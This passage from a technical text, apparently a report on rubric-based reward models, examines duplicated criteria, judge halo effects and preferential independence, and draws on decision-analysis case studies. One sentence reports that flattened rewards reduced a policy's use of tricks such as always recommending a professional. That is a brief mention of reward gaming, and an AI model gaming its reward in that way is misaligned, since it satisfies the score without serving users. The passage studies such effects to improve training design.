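### Dependence that overall quality does not explain

Good responses tend to do well on most criteria, so a fairer test for duplicates asks whether two criteria are related more closely than overall quality would explain. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, provides one. Each response has a quality z, and each criterion j has a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which is how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. The probability of meeting the criterion is

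P(pass criterion j, given z) = F(a_j(z − b_j))

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When quality equals the criterion's difficulty, the probability is one half.

The theory normally assumes *local independence*, which means that among responses of the same quality, the verdict on one criterion gives no information about the verdict on another. Duplicate criteria break this assumption. For example, responses of one quality level might have a 0.6 probability of meeting each of two criteria. The probability of meeting both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the verdicts are independent, but 0.6 if the second criterion is a copy of the first. A probability above 0.36 is therefore evidence of a connection between the two criteria beyond general quality.

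Yazdani and colleagues ran this kind of check on rubrics from four datasets, two of them in science and one in medicine. They measured how much knowing one verdict reduces the uncertainty about another. Overall quality accounted for 73 to 85% of that reduction, depending on the dataset. The remaining dependence was concentrated among criteria with similar wording. The share of pairs with leftover dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the rate expected by chance for the most similarly worded pairs, but within 0.7 points of that rate for the least similar.

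Reading and scoring therefore identify the same pairs, which makes each method more credible. Plain correlations can also mislead when used to shorten a list, because most of the correlation between criteria in these rubrics came from general quality rather than a specific link between two criteria.

They also hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. If a criterion were fully redundant, the prediction would be nearly perfect. Given one response that met the criterion and one that didn't, the method ranked them correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So on average, a criterion's verdict contains a good deal of information that a single quality estimate from the other verdicts can't recover, though a few pairs of criteria could still be exact copies.

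The test can miss duplicates because it estimates quality from the same verdicts it checks for overlap. If five of a rubric's eight criteria are about accuracy, the fitted "quality" will mostly be accuracy, and much of the overlap among the five will look like the effect of general quality. The test will therefore catch a few duplicates in a varied list but may miss a concern repeated throughout, which anyone reading the list would notice at once.

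The model also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises. This may not be true of stakeholders' criteria, because some, such as completeness and brevity, can conflict. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need more than one quality scale.

They also use the quality estimate as the training reward, in place of the weighted sum. This doesn't fix double counting, because the formula treats each verdict as separate evidence, even when criteria duplicate each other. It also weights each criterion by how well it distinguishes responses, rather than by the importance stakeholders gave it. A developer who wants to keep the stakeholders' weights can use the model to look for overlap without adopting its reward.

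### Taking criteria away and adding more

The remove-one test can also be run as an experiment. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an existing dataset in which most examples have at least seven criteria. They randomly masked one to three of the criteria and their attached reasons in the training data, then retrained a reward model to predict which of two responses people preferred. The original model was right 95.65% of the time. The three retrained models scored 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37%, so the largest loss was 0.42 percentage points.

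The result shows that the reward model could do without some of the criteria. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that many of them are redundant, but duplication is only one possible reason. Random masking also removes criteria that are irrelevant to the choice. The reward model also takes both responses as input, and may score the better one higher without a criterion that describes the difference. And removing a criterion that decides one comparison in 500 can lower accuracy by only 0.2 points, even if those are the comparisons that a group of stakeholders cares about most.

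Yazdani and colleagues reduced the amount of judging without permanently removing any criterion. At each training step, their method chose the half of the criteria expected to give the most information about the current responses. The trained model met about 73.4% of the criteria, as did a model trained on the usual weighted sum with every criterion judged. It scored about 1.2 points lower than their own method with full judging, and choosing the half at random lowered the score by 1.6. Much of the information in a rubric is therefore predictable at any one step, but which part is predictable changes with the responses, so the savings are a weaker reason to delete a criterion than they seem.

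*ARCO* takes the opposite approach and asks for longer rubrics. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by searching for information in several steps. A second model writes a few criteria for each step and scores the step on each one, and the average score is the reward. In one experiment, the researchers set the number of criteria to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, then grouped each step's criteria by meaning.

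Asking a model for a longer list of criteria mostly produced more ways of saying the same things, and nine criteria covered only about three themes. Exact copies were rare. Most duplicates were paraphrases, which a search for identical text would miss. The agent did best with three criteria, when 42.8% of its answers exactly matched the reference. It did worse with five and seven and partly recovered with nine.

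Tian and colleagues interpret the paraphrases as useful emphasis, with the model repeating a theme because it matters more at that step. Repetition does add weight, since a theme with five of the nine criteria gets 5/9 of the weight in a plain average. But they did not compare the repeated criteria with a version that states each theme once and gives it an explicit weight, so it remains unclear whether the model repeats the right themes. Even if repetition helps performance, it is hard to defend in a rubric meant to represent stakeholders, because the weights would depend on how many ways the model found to phrase each concern and readers could not easily see them.

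### When the judge cannot tell criteria apart

A weakness of every test based on scores is that two criteria can have nearly identical scores either because they overlap or because the judge fails to distinguish them. Psychologists call the second problem a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression affects the ratings of separate qualities. For example, a judge may give a response higher marks for accuracy, clarity and safety because it sounds confident.

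Strong halo makes the weights useless. If the judge gives a response the same score s on every criterion, the reward is

R = Σ u_k s = s

because the weights u_k sum to 1. Stakeholders could then argue for weeks about whether safety deserves 0.3 or 0.5 without changing any reward.

Merging accuracy and clarity because one judge confuses them would be a mistake. They are different qualities, and a better judge, or the same judge with clearer instructions, might score them separately, which a merged criterion would prevent.

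A developer can test for halo by taking an accurate, clear answer and making three variants: one with a wrong dose but the same sentence structure, one with correct facts in confusing prose, and one with both faults. The wrong dose should lower only the accuracy score, and the confusing prose should lower only the clarity score. If the wrong dose also lowers the clarity score, the judge's assessment of accuracy is influencing its assessment of clarity. The wording of the two criteria can't explain that drop, because the edit didn't change how clearly the response reads.

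RM-Bench, a test for reward models, uses a similar idea. It pairs correct responses with incorrect ones and varies their style, so that in the easy comparisons the correct response has the more attractive style and in the hard ones the incorrect response does. Liu and colleagues report results for several models:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, returns a single score | 91.8% | 44.8% |
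| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, returns a single score | 89.0% | 46.6% |
| CDRRM-14B, judges with written criteria | 90.9% | 83.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the two models that return a single score did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. The model with written criteria lost far less accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the models also differ in size and training. It measures overall preference rather than scores on separate criteria, so a judge could do well on it and still confuse clarity with, say, warmth.

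Another check is to compare the judge's scores with people's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 with people's accuracy scores, which looks respectable, but also at 0.57 with people's clarity scores. Whether the 0.57 is a problem depends on how strongly people's own accuracy and clarity scores correlate. If they correlate at 0.90, we would expect a judge that tracked only accuracy to correlate at about 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 with people's clarity scores, so 0.57 is unremarkable. If they correlate at only 0.30, the expected figure is 0.18, and the judge's accuracy scores must reflect much besides accuracy. Without the human correlation, a developer couldn't tell whether the judge was mixing up the two criteria or reflecting a relation that exists in the responses.

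People are also subject to halo, so the baseline is most useful if a different person scores each criterion. In the consulting study, one expert scored all five criteria for each response, and a second reviewed the scores but didn't grade the response independently. Some of the correlation between criteria may therefore come from the graders' general impressions. Halo is unlikely to explain all of it, because halo alone would tend to raise the correlations for all pairs by similar amounts, and they ranged from 0.45 to 0.74.

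Consistent verdicts can still be biased. Yazdani and colleagues had a judge give three verdicts on the same response and criterion, and on average only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority. Dixit and Hosseini found that different models largely agreed on whether a response met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Both results suggest little random error, but a judge that always rewards length will repeat its verdicts, and another model that also rewards length will agree with it.

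Item response theory can't remove such a bias either, because a fault that raises every score looks just like quality. Yazdani and colleagues added simulated judging errors to clean verdicts and compared their quality estimate with a simple count of the criteria met. Their estimate stayed closer to the clean result than the count did when the errors affected only some of the criteria, but the count did slightly better when the simulated judge was lenient towards longer responses on all criteria. Halo also affects scores across the criteria, so the developer has to check for it with edited responses or independent human scores before using the judge's correlations to shorten the list.

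## Testing whether criteria can be scored separately and added

The total score can be wrong even if a judge scores every criterion correctly. Adding the scores assumes that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the response scores on the others, and stakeholders may disagree with that assumption. The developer has to ask them, because rereading the list or correlating the judge's scores won't reveal their preferences.

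### Preferential independence

A group of criteria is *preferentially independent* of the other criteria if, when two responses differ only on that group, people's preference between them doesn't depend on the levels the two responses share on the other criteria. If this holds for every group, the criteria are mutually preferentially independent.

Suppose Morton's house buyer would pay £20,000 for a nearby pool if there is no park, but only £5,000 if there is one. If the pool costs £10,000, the buyer will pay for it only where there is no park. Each criterion passes the test on its own, since the buyer always prefers having a pool and always prefers a lower price. But pool and price fail as a pair, because the trade-off between them depends on the park. Bouyssou and Pirlot call the version for single criteria *weak independence*, but the additive model needs the full version, which also covers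 groups of criteria.

The trade-off between two criteria may still depend on the levels of those two. If the third citation in an answer is worth less than the first, a curved scale for citations can represent that.

Two criteria are preferentially independent if how much people value one doesn't depend on the level of the other, whether or not the two are correlated. For example, if people value clarity equally at every level of accuracy, clarity is preferentially independent of accuracy even if the two rise and fall together in almost every response. If people want warmth only in accurate answers, warmth is not preferentially independent of accuracy, even if the two are uncorrelated.

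### When an additive function exists

The main theorem in Bouyssou and Pirlot covers one person's preferences over three or more criteria. It has two background assumptions:

- At least three criteria matter, meaning that a change in any one of them alone can affect the person's choice.
- The scales are fine enough (*restricted solvability*). If a response beats an alternative when one criterion is high and loses to it when that criterion is low, some level in between makes the two equally good.

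Given these, there are scales v_i for which

a is at least as good as b ⇔ Σ v_i(a_i) ≥ Σ v_i(b_i)

if and only if the person can rank all options consistently, the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, and an *Archimedean condition* holds. The last of these means that enough steps of equal value, however small, will cover the distance between any two levels of a criterion. With only two criteria, independence is too weak and the theorem needs a further condition.

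The theorem shows that suitable scales exist, but a judge's ratings from 0 to 100 may not be those scales. MCDA analysts build the scales from people's answers about trade-offs so that the values can be added, a step that a developer skips by adding raw ratings.

Yes-or-no criteria violate the solvability assumption because they have no levels in between. On such coarse scales, independence doesn't guarantee that an additive function can represent the ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with nine options, built from two criteria with three levels each. Their ranking of these options passes every independence check, but no sum of separate scores can reproduce it.

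Coarse scales allow a more direct test. Each judgment that a is better than b becomes an inequality, Σ v_i(a_i) > Σ v_i(b_i), where the unknowns are the values of the levels. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, either finds values that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If none exist, the developer can look for the values that contradict the fewest judgments and ask the person to reconsider those judgments. Passing the test means little if the person has compared only a few pairs, because a few inequalities are easy to satisfy.

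### Why a correct ranking is not enough for training

Even an additive function that ranks all responses correctly can be the wrong reward. Because training maximises the average reward, it matters how far apart the scores are as well as which is higher. Suppose stakeholders value four kinds of answer as in the first row of this table, with invented numbers:

| | Accurate, clear | Accurate, unclear | Inaccurate, clear | Inaccurate, unclear |
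|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to stakeholders | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum ranks the four kinds of answer correctly, but it can give the same average score to two policies that stakeholders value differently. In one example, half of the first policy's answers are accurate and clear, and half are neither. Half of the second policy's answers are accurate but unclear, and half are clear but inaccurate. Their average values to stakeholders are 0.5 and 0.15, but the sum gives both an average of 0.5. Changing the weights doesn't separate them. With any fixed weights, the average depends only on how often a policy meets each criterion, and both policies are accurate half the time and clear half the time.

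For averages to come out right, people's preferences must meet a stronger condition called *additive independence*. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, set it out, drawing on the textbook by Keeney and Howard Raiffa. For two criteria with levels a, a′ and b, b′, a person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 50% chance of (a, b) and a 50% chance of (a′, b′)
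- a 50% chance of (a, b′) and a 50% chance of (a′, b)

The two policies above are lotteries of exactly this kind, so anyone who prefers one of them violates the condition.

Two rewards that rank responses identically can train very different policies. Under the usual objective, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that people would prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1 and the usual reward scale, training multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10. If the reward is instead the logarithm of those percentages, the factor is only 1.01.

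People's attitudes to risk matter for the same reason. In *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, Langhans and Lienert (2016) asked three river scientists to choose between a river whose state was certain and a gamble between a better and a worse state. None of the scientists was risk-neutral, so the average of their value scores would not have predicted their choices.

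### A warm answer that is wrong

Suppose the stakeholders of the health assistant want correct answers to be warm, because people who feel at ease keep reading and ask questions. If an answer is wrong, they would rather it were cold, because warmth makes people more likely to believe it. If an additive function fitted both preferences, then

v_A(correct) + v_W(warm) > v_A(correct) + v_W(cold), so v_W(warm) > v_W(cold)

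v_A(wrong) + v_W(cold) > v_A(wrong) + v_W(warm), so v_W(cold) > v_W(warm)

These contradict each other, so no scale or weight for warmth can fit both. If warmth has a positive weight, training also makes wrong answers warmer. The problem is worst on hard questions, where the responses in a group may all be wrong. Accuracy then cancels out, and warmth helps determine which wrong answer the policy learns to give more often.

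### Questions that reveal dependence

The developer can find such cases by asking each question twice, changing only the criterion that should not affect the answer. Lotteries are easier to understand when presented as a choice between two assistants.

| Question | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Both answers give the right dose. Do you prefer the warm one or the cold one? What if both give the wrong dose? | The choice reverses, so no sum can fit. |
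| How much clarity would you give up for a full list of side effects if the answer is warm? What if it is cold? | The amounts differ, so the trade-off depends on warmth. |
| Half of one assistant's answers are accurate and clear, and half are neither. Another's are either accurate but unclear or clear but inaccurate, half and half. Which would you offer to patients? | Any firm preference means that averages of a sum will mislead. |

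A long list has too many pairs to test them all this way. The best concerns to test first are those that matter to someone as a means to something else, since a means is often useful only under certain conditions. The doctor who wants warmth so that patients describe their symptoms may value it differently when the answer is wrong. A lonely patient who values warmth for itself may value it just as much whether the answer is right or wrong, so a sum could fit that patient's preferences well. How to combine the preferences of people who answer differently is a separate problem.

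For numerical scales, Abdellaoui and Gonzales suggest fixing one criterion at three evenly spaced levels. At each level, the analyst asks which guaranteed score on the other criterion would be as good as a 50–50 chance of a high or a low one. The three answers should agree, apart from small errors. But lottery questions are hard to answer, and experiments have found that the resulting utility curve depends on the probabilities used in the questions. A reversed choice between two concrete answers is therefore stronger evidence against scoring the criteria separately than a small difference between two numbers.

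### Wanting balance is a different problem

Some stakeholders object to any sum because it lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. Take one response that scores 1 on usefulness and 0 on safety, and another that scores 0.45 on both:

| Rule | (1, 0) | (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Equal-weight sum of square roots | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 |

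Preferring the balanced response doesn't violate preferential independence. The second row is still a sum, and the balanced response scores higher there because a square-root scale makes the first improvements on each criterion worth the most. People often value things this way. The fish expert in Langhans and Lienert's study considered the first 300 adults of a river fish, the nase, worth as much as the next 1,700, because a population needs a minimum number to survive.

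The geometric mean is also a sum in disguise. For positive scores a and b,

log √(ab) = ½ log a + ½ log b

so adding logarithms gives the same ranking. At zero the logarithm doesn't exist, and a score of zero acts as a veto. The equivalence doesn't extend to averages. Suppose one policy always scores 0.25 on both criteria, while another scores 0.64 on both half the time and 0.01 on both otherwise. By the average geometric mean, the uneven policy wins by 0.325 to 0.25. By the average logarithm it loses by −2.53 to −1.39.

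Using the lowest criterion score as the overall score violates independence. If safety is 0.3, raising usefulness from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the overall score, but if safety is 1, the same increase raises it by 0.4.

None of these rules solves the warmth problem, because none lowers the overall score when an answer improves on one criterion. They all score a warm wrong answer at least as high as a cold wrong one.

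### Changing the criteria

Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many writers blame failures of independence almost entirely on badly chosen criteria. In one of their examples, a person prefers pizza to steak but doesn't want pizza two days running. Adding variety as a criterion removes the dependence between the two meals.

The same approach works for warmth. The developer can replace "warm" with "tone suits the facts", which a response meets if it is correct and warm or wrong and cold. With a weight of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, the four kinds of answer score as follows:

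| Answer | Accuracy | Tone suits the facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, warm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Correct, cold | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, cold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, warm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the order the stakeholders wanted, and the formula is still a sum. The effect of warmth depends on accuracy, since it adds 0.2 to the score of a correct answer and subtracts 0.2 from the score of a wrong one.

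The policy often can't tell whether its answer is right, so training pushes it towards warmth whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Stakeholders may want it to be more cautious. If warmth in a wrong answer does c times as much harm as warmth in a correct one does good, then warmth does more good than harm on average only when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, that is 80%. The developer therefore needs to ask stakeholders for c. The judge also needs a reliable way to check facts, because a warm wrong answer that it mistakes for a correct one gets 1 instead of 0.

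Sometimes a clearer division between criteria is enough. *MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) scores replies to people in distress on practical help and on emotional quality. Good advice can hurt if it comes before the person has finished explaining, so *MINT* deducts points for bad timing under emotional quality only. The score for practical help then measures only how concrete and relevant the advice is.

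A gate is the easiest of these changes to make, since stakeholders only have to agree on what counts as a failure. If any wrong dose sets the whole reward to zero, warmth can't raise the score of an answer that contains one. But warm and cold answers with a wrong dose then score the same, and if every response in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that group.

A gate also doesn't prevent trade-offs across responses. Suppose one policy never gives a wrong dose and averages 0.5 on the other criteria. Another gives a wrong dose once in 50 answers and averages 0.6 on the rest. The second policy's average reward is 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.59, so training to maximize average reward favors it. To limit the rate of wrong doses, the developer has to measure it separately or make the penalty much larger.

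### Changing the formula

If new criteria don't remove the dependence, or stakeholders want to keep the ones they have, the developer can combine the scores differently. The *multiplicative form* adds an interaction term to the sum. For two criteria it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂ u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1 and the constants make the best possible total 1. If the house buyer values a park alone at 0.7, a pool alone at 0.6 and both together at 1, the interaction term is −0.3, so a pool adds only 0.3 when there is already a park. A negative k means that the criteria are partial substitutes, and a positive k means that each is worth more when the other is present.

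The multiplicative form needs only *utility independence*, a weaker condition than additive independence. It means that people's choices between lotteries on some criteria don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. The form has a single constant k however many criteria there are, so it can't represent accuracy and citations as substitutes and accuracy and clarity as complements in the same rubric. It also can't represent a reversal such as the one for warmth.

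The *Choquet integral* can handle both kinds of pair. It replaces the weights with a *capacity* μ, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every combination of criteria and doesn't have to add up. *Capacity* is also a term in the theory of choice under uncertainty, where, as *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (2016) recounts, David Schmeidler used one in place of probability. For two criteria, the integral is

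lower score + μ(criterion with the higher score) × (higher score − lower score)

Suppose usefulness alone has a capacity of 0.2 and safety alone has 0.3. The response with scores (1, 0) then gets 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the balanced one gets 0.45. If the two capacities added to 1, the result would be an ordinary weighted sum, and if both were 0, it would be the lower of the two scores.

The formulas differ greatly in how much they require from stakeholders. For twelve criteria, once each has its own scale, the developer needs:

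| Formula | Further numbers to elicit |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11 |
| Multiplicative form | 12 |
| Minimum | 0 |
| Choquet integral | 4,094 |

Analysts who use the Choquet integral usually model interactions only between pairs of criteria, to keep the number of weights manageable. Both the Choquet integral and the minimum require scores that are comparable across criteria, so that 0.45 on safety is as good as 0.45 on usefulness.

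Taking the minimum also makes the score more sensitive to a judge's mistakes. With yes-or-no verdicts, a response gets 1 only if it passes every criterion. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, a perfect response scored on a twelve-item rubric gets 0 with probability 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With a sum, one such mistake lowers the score by only that criterion's weight.

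### Evidence from stakeholders

The best evidence that people's preferences can violate the additive model comes from Swiss water management. For *The need for unconventional value aggregation techniques* (2019), Reichert, Niederberger and colleagues asked people from federal and cantonal authorities and environmental consultancies what the ideal physical state of a lake shore is. The value functions derived from their answers were strongly non-additive. The researchers recommend testing additivity in each project and changing the formula if it doesn't hold.

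They also give a reason not to rely entirely on redefining the criteria. Stakeholders decide which criteria describe the system, and the analyst's task is to find the function that fits their preferences. A developer who keeps rewriting criteria until their scores can be added may end up with a list that the stakeholders no longer recognise.

In their river study, Langhans and Lienert explained the sum, the minimum and the multiplicative form to six experts, who then chose a rule for each branch of a hierarchy of objectives. The experts chose the multiplicative form in 37 of 49 cases and the sum in the other 12.

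This is weaker evidence against additivity than it looks, because the experts chose a formula directly and the researchers did not derive it from the experts' trade-offs. Two experts wanted the multiplicative form at the top level because a river's physical, chemical and biological states are closely connected. But that connection is causal, and people can value causally linked things independently. A hydraulic engineer chose the sum throughout, even for objectives he knew to be dependent, because he thought a simple formula was more transparent and harder to manipulate.

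The experts also found the interaction hard to quantify. Their answers on its strength differed widely in 41% of cases, compared with 14% for the weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they could choose from only four values for the interaction, and the multiplicative form was new to all of them. Still, a developer who adds an interaction term should probably expect more disagreement about its size than about the weights. The interviews also took two to five hours each, with two rounds per expert.

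In *Identifying non-additive multi-attribute value functions based on uncertain indifference statements* (2019), Haag, Lienert and colleagues test for interactions between criteria without asking about them directly. They ask several ordinary trade-off questions about each pair of criteria, starting from different levels. They then use a statistical model that allows for imprecise answers to estimate the value function and compare additive and non-additive candidates. They tried this method with four experts on the ecological state of rivers and concluded that non-additive functions were worth considering.

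For a reward model, this is a better approach than asking stakeholders to choose a formula, because they only have to say which changes would cancel out. It still requires a lot from each person, so it suits a small panel better than a survey of a thousand people. All these studies are about rivers and lakes, and they don't show how often preferences about a model's answers fail the same test. They also don't establish how much harm an additive approximation does, which Theodor Stewart studied by simulation.

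### Rewards that favour balance

Researchers who train language models have mostly worked on compensation. In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a reward for responses that are good on every property, a logical AND. They call a response good on a property if people would prefer it to a reference answer, and they assume that, for a given response, the judgments on different properties are independent. The probability of being good on all of them is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

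log P(good on all) = Σ log P(good on property i)

In the paper's example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the usual reward scores gives both responses the same total, so training wouldn't favour either. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the new reward raises the balanced response's likelihood relative to the other's by a factor of about 1.8.

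In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, this method improved on the original model on both criteria more often than the best weighted sum of the usual scores did. The models were small by current standards, and part of the gain came from flattening very high rewards, which reduced the policy's use of tricks such as always recommending a professional.

The logical AND is still an additive reward, with each score first put on a curved scale, so it has the same problem with warmth. Raising the probability of "good on warmth" from 0.2 to 0.9 adds log 4.5 to the reward whether the answer is right or wrong. The independence assumption is about how people judge a response, and it doesn't imply that their preferences are independent.

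Tu and colleagues use the minimum instead. For each turn in a conversation, they sample eight replies and score each for practical help and emotional quality. The reply with the best weaker score becomes the good example and the one with the worst weaker score the bad example. They then train the policy directly on these pairs. The rule is one end of a family of averages,

M_p(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p)/2)^(1/p)

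which gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to −∞.

In emotional-support conversations, the weaker of the two scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64, and both scores improved. In price negotiations, the weaker score rose on average from 0.583 to 0.657. The benefit depended on how unbalanced the starting model was. In whole negotiations with a simulated buyer, the trained model's lead over an already balanced starting model shrank from 0.077 on the first turn to 0.001 over eight turns.

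The main experiments compare the trained policy with its starting model, but not with a policy trained on pairs chosen by the sum. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the best of eight replies, regardless of how the best is chosen. The same judge also selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the figures could include improvements that would not appear in another judge's scores.

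## Deciding what to drop, merge or turn into a gate

The developer of the health assistant now knows which concerns are ends, which criteria overlap and which can't simply be added, but still has to decide what to keep. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook suggests asking the decision maker whether leaving a criterion out could change the best choice. Marttunen and colleagues think analysts rarely use this test because the question is hard to answer in one's head. They propose estimating how relevant each criterion is, looking at the correlations, then removing the weakest candidates and checking whether the ranking changes.

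### Importance times range

In the first step, *relevancy analysis*, an expert rates each criterion's general importance and how far apart the best and worst options are on it. Preliminary questions about the values at stake, the laws that apply and how easily damage occurs help the expert rate importance. Ratings of low, moderate, high and very high count as 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the analyst multiplies the two ratings. A product of up to 0.15 means low relevance, up to 0.3 moderate, up to 0.6 high, and above 0.6 very high.

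A weight in MCDA depends on the same two factors, so their product is a rough early estimate of it. The method helps most with criteria that everybody considers important but on which the options hardly differ. In the Swiss case below, one measure of groundwater quality ranged only from 0.75 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, while annual cost ranged from 50 to 540 francs per person.

With invented ratings, four criteria for the health assistant might come out like this:

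| Criterion | Importance | Range among current responses | Product | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Very high |
| Clarity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | High |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Moderate |
| No brand promotion | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Low |

Dropping brand promotion is risky for a reward model, though an analyst choosing between fixed options could do it. The range is narrow because the current policy seldom promotes brands, and training can change that. If naming a product makes an answer look more specific and the judge rewards specific answers, a policy with no penalty for brand names may start using them. A narrow range is therefore not a good reason to drop a criterion from a reward, though low importance is. Such a narrow-range criterion may work better as a gate.

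### Removing six objectives from a Swiss wastewater plan

Three wastewater treatment plants near Zürich were running close to capacity, and from 2010 to 2014 a project compared 13 options for the system with the help of ten stakeholders. The project started with 19 objectives but dropped one because all 13 options scored the same on it, which left 18 to analyse. Marttunen and colleagues later used the project's data to test whether a shorter list of objectives would have led to the same choice.

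A water engineer rated the relevance of the objectives and scored five of them very high: the share of necessary repairs carried out by 2050, infections from direct contact with wastewater, annual cost, the chemical state of rivers, and sewer failures.

Of the 153 pairs of objectives, 15 had a correlation above 0.8. Four clearly different objectives correlated at 0.9 or more with each other: sewer failures, drainage capacity, infections from direct contact, and the space that treatment units take up on private property. Planners had built the options from packages of measures, so an option tended to do well or badly on several objectives at once. Marttunen and colleagues found it difficult to decide from the statistics alone which objectives to include.

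The sensitivity analysis started with equal weights for all objectives and then changed one weight at a time, to 0 and to 0.25. For 12 of the 18 objectives, this did not change the ranking of the top five options. Changing the weight on the time residents would spend maintaining treatment units at home had the largest effect, moving the best option to fourth place.

They then chose six objectives to remove:

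| Removed objective | Relevance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of management and operations | Low | Low |
| Groundwater contamination from leaking sewers | Low | Low |
| Unnecessary road works | Low | Moderate |
| Increase in costs over time | Low | Moderate |
| Space needed on private property | Moderate | Low |
| Electricity use | Moderate | Low |

Finally, they rescaled each stakeholder's own weights after the removal and used them to recalculate the ranking. The top three options stayed in the same order for seven of the ten stakeholders. The first and second options changed places for one stakeholder, and the third and fourth changed places for the other two.

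The result depends partly on the data. Fifty-nine pairs of objectives had a positive correlation above 0.4, while 20 had a comparably negative one. When options that do well on one objective usually do well on others, the remaining objectives carry much of the information in the removed ones. Removing electricity use is more surprising, because it conflicted with most other objectives and had a correlation of −1.0 with infections from indirect contact. Marttunen and colleagues regard strong negative correlations as a sign of trade-offs that could decide the outcome. Removing electricity use may have done little harm because cost, flexibility and citizens' say in decisions also conflicted with most objectives, and all three stayed on the list.

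The study has important limits. It was retrospective, and no stakeholder had a chance to object to the shorter list. One person rated the relevance of the objectives, and Marttunen and colleagues point out that someone else might have rated them differently, since the stakeholders' weights varied widely. Answering five questions per objective can take more effort than the shorter list saves, so they advise comparing the two before deciding to use the method. Some questions also didn't suit technical objectives such as the quality of management, so they suggest using only the two main questions as an alternative.

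Their second case, from Finland, ranked 48 watersheds by the risk that new peat extraction would pose to water quality. Eleven of its 16 objectives had very high relevance, and no pair had a correlation above 0.8. Only waterfowl hunting and flood risk had low relevance, and the original team had dropped both early. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the consultant who did the rating had taken part in the original study. But the case shows that there may be little to cut from a list of 16.

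A stable top three is enough for choosing one wastewater system, but in training the order of every response in a group matters. The developer should therefore count the pairs of responses that change order when a criterion is removed, and read those pairs even if there are only a few.

### Why simulations find less stability

Removing even the least important criterion often changes a ranking of random options. In *Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability*, Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun (2025) generated 900,000 decision problems, each with ten options, random scores and random weights. They removed the criterion with the lowest weight, spread its weight over the others and ranked the options again, repeating this until the ranking changed or only two criteria remained. They tried four similar scoring methods.

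| | 4 criteria | 12 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the first removal changed the ranking | 76–80% | 32–37% |
| Average similarity of the changed ranking to the original (1 = identical) | 0.94–0.95 | 0.97–0.98 |

With twelve criteria, three removals were enough to change the ranking in 85 to 88% of runs, and six in more than 99%.

Więckowski and colleagues count any change in the ranking of the ten options, including a swap between the eighth and ninth, while the Swiss result is about the top three. The Swiss team also chose what to remove by relevance and sensitivity, whereas in the simulation the choice depended only on weight.

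The biggest difference is probably in the data. Random scores are unrelated, so each criterion contains information that no other criterion has. Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights and equal spread, every pair has the same correlation r, and the developer keeps n of them. Then the correlation between the short total and the full total is

√( n(1 + (m − 1)r) / (m(1 + (n − 1)r)) )

If 12 of 18 criteria with equal weights and variances are kept, the new total score has a correlation with the original total of 0.82 if the criteria are unrelated, and 0.99 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Criteria for language models are usually closer to the second case, because good responses tend to do well on most of them. A short list will therefore often rank existing responses in almost the same order as the long one. It may do worse on responses the model produces as it is trained, because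 training favours responses that do well on the remaining criteria, even if they do badly on the dropped ones.

Stewart (1996) simulated a more difficult choice, in which no option was better than another on every criterion. The simulated decision makers had additive preferences over an ideal list of criteria, but the analyst's list omitted or confounded some of them, and the decision makers answered questions inconsistently. Additive scores still recovered the ideal ranking well, as long as the flaws were moderate and the analyst carefully modelled how the value of an improvement changes with the level already reached.

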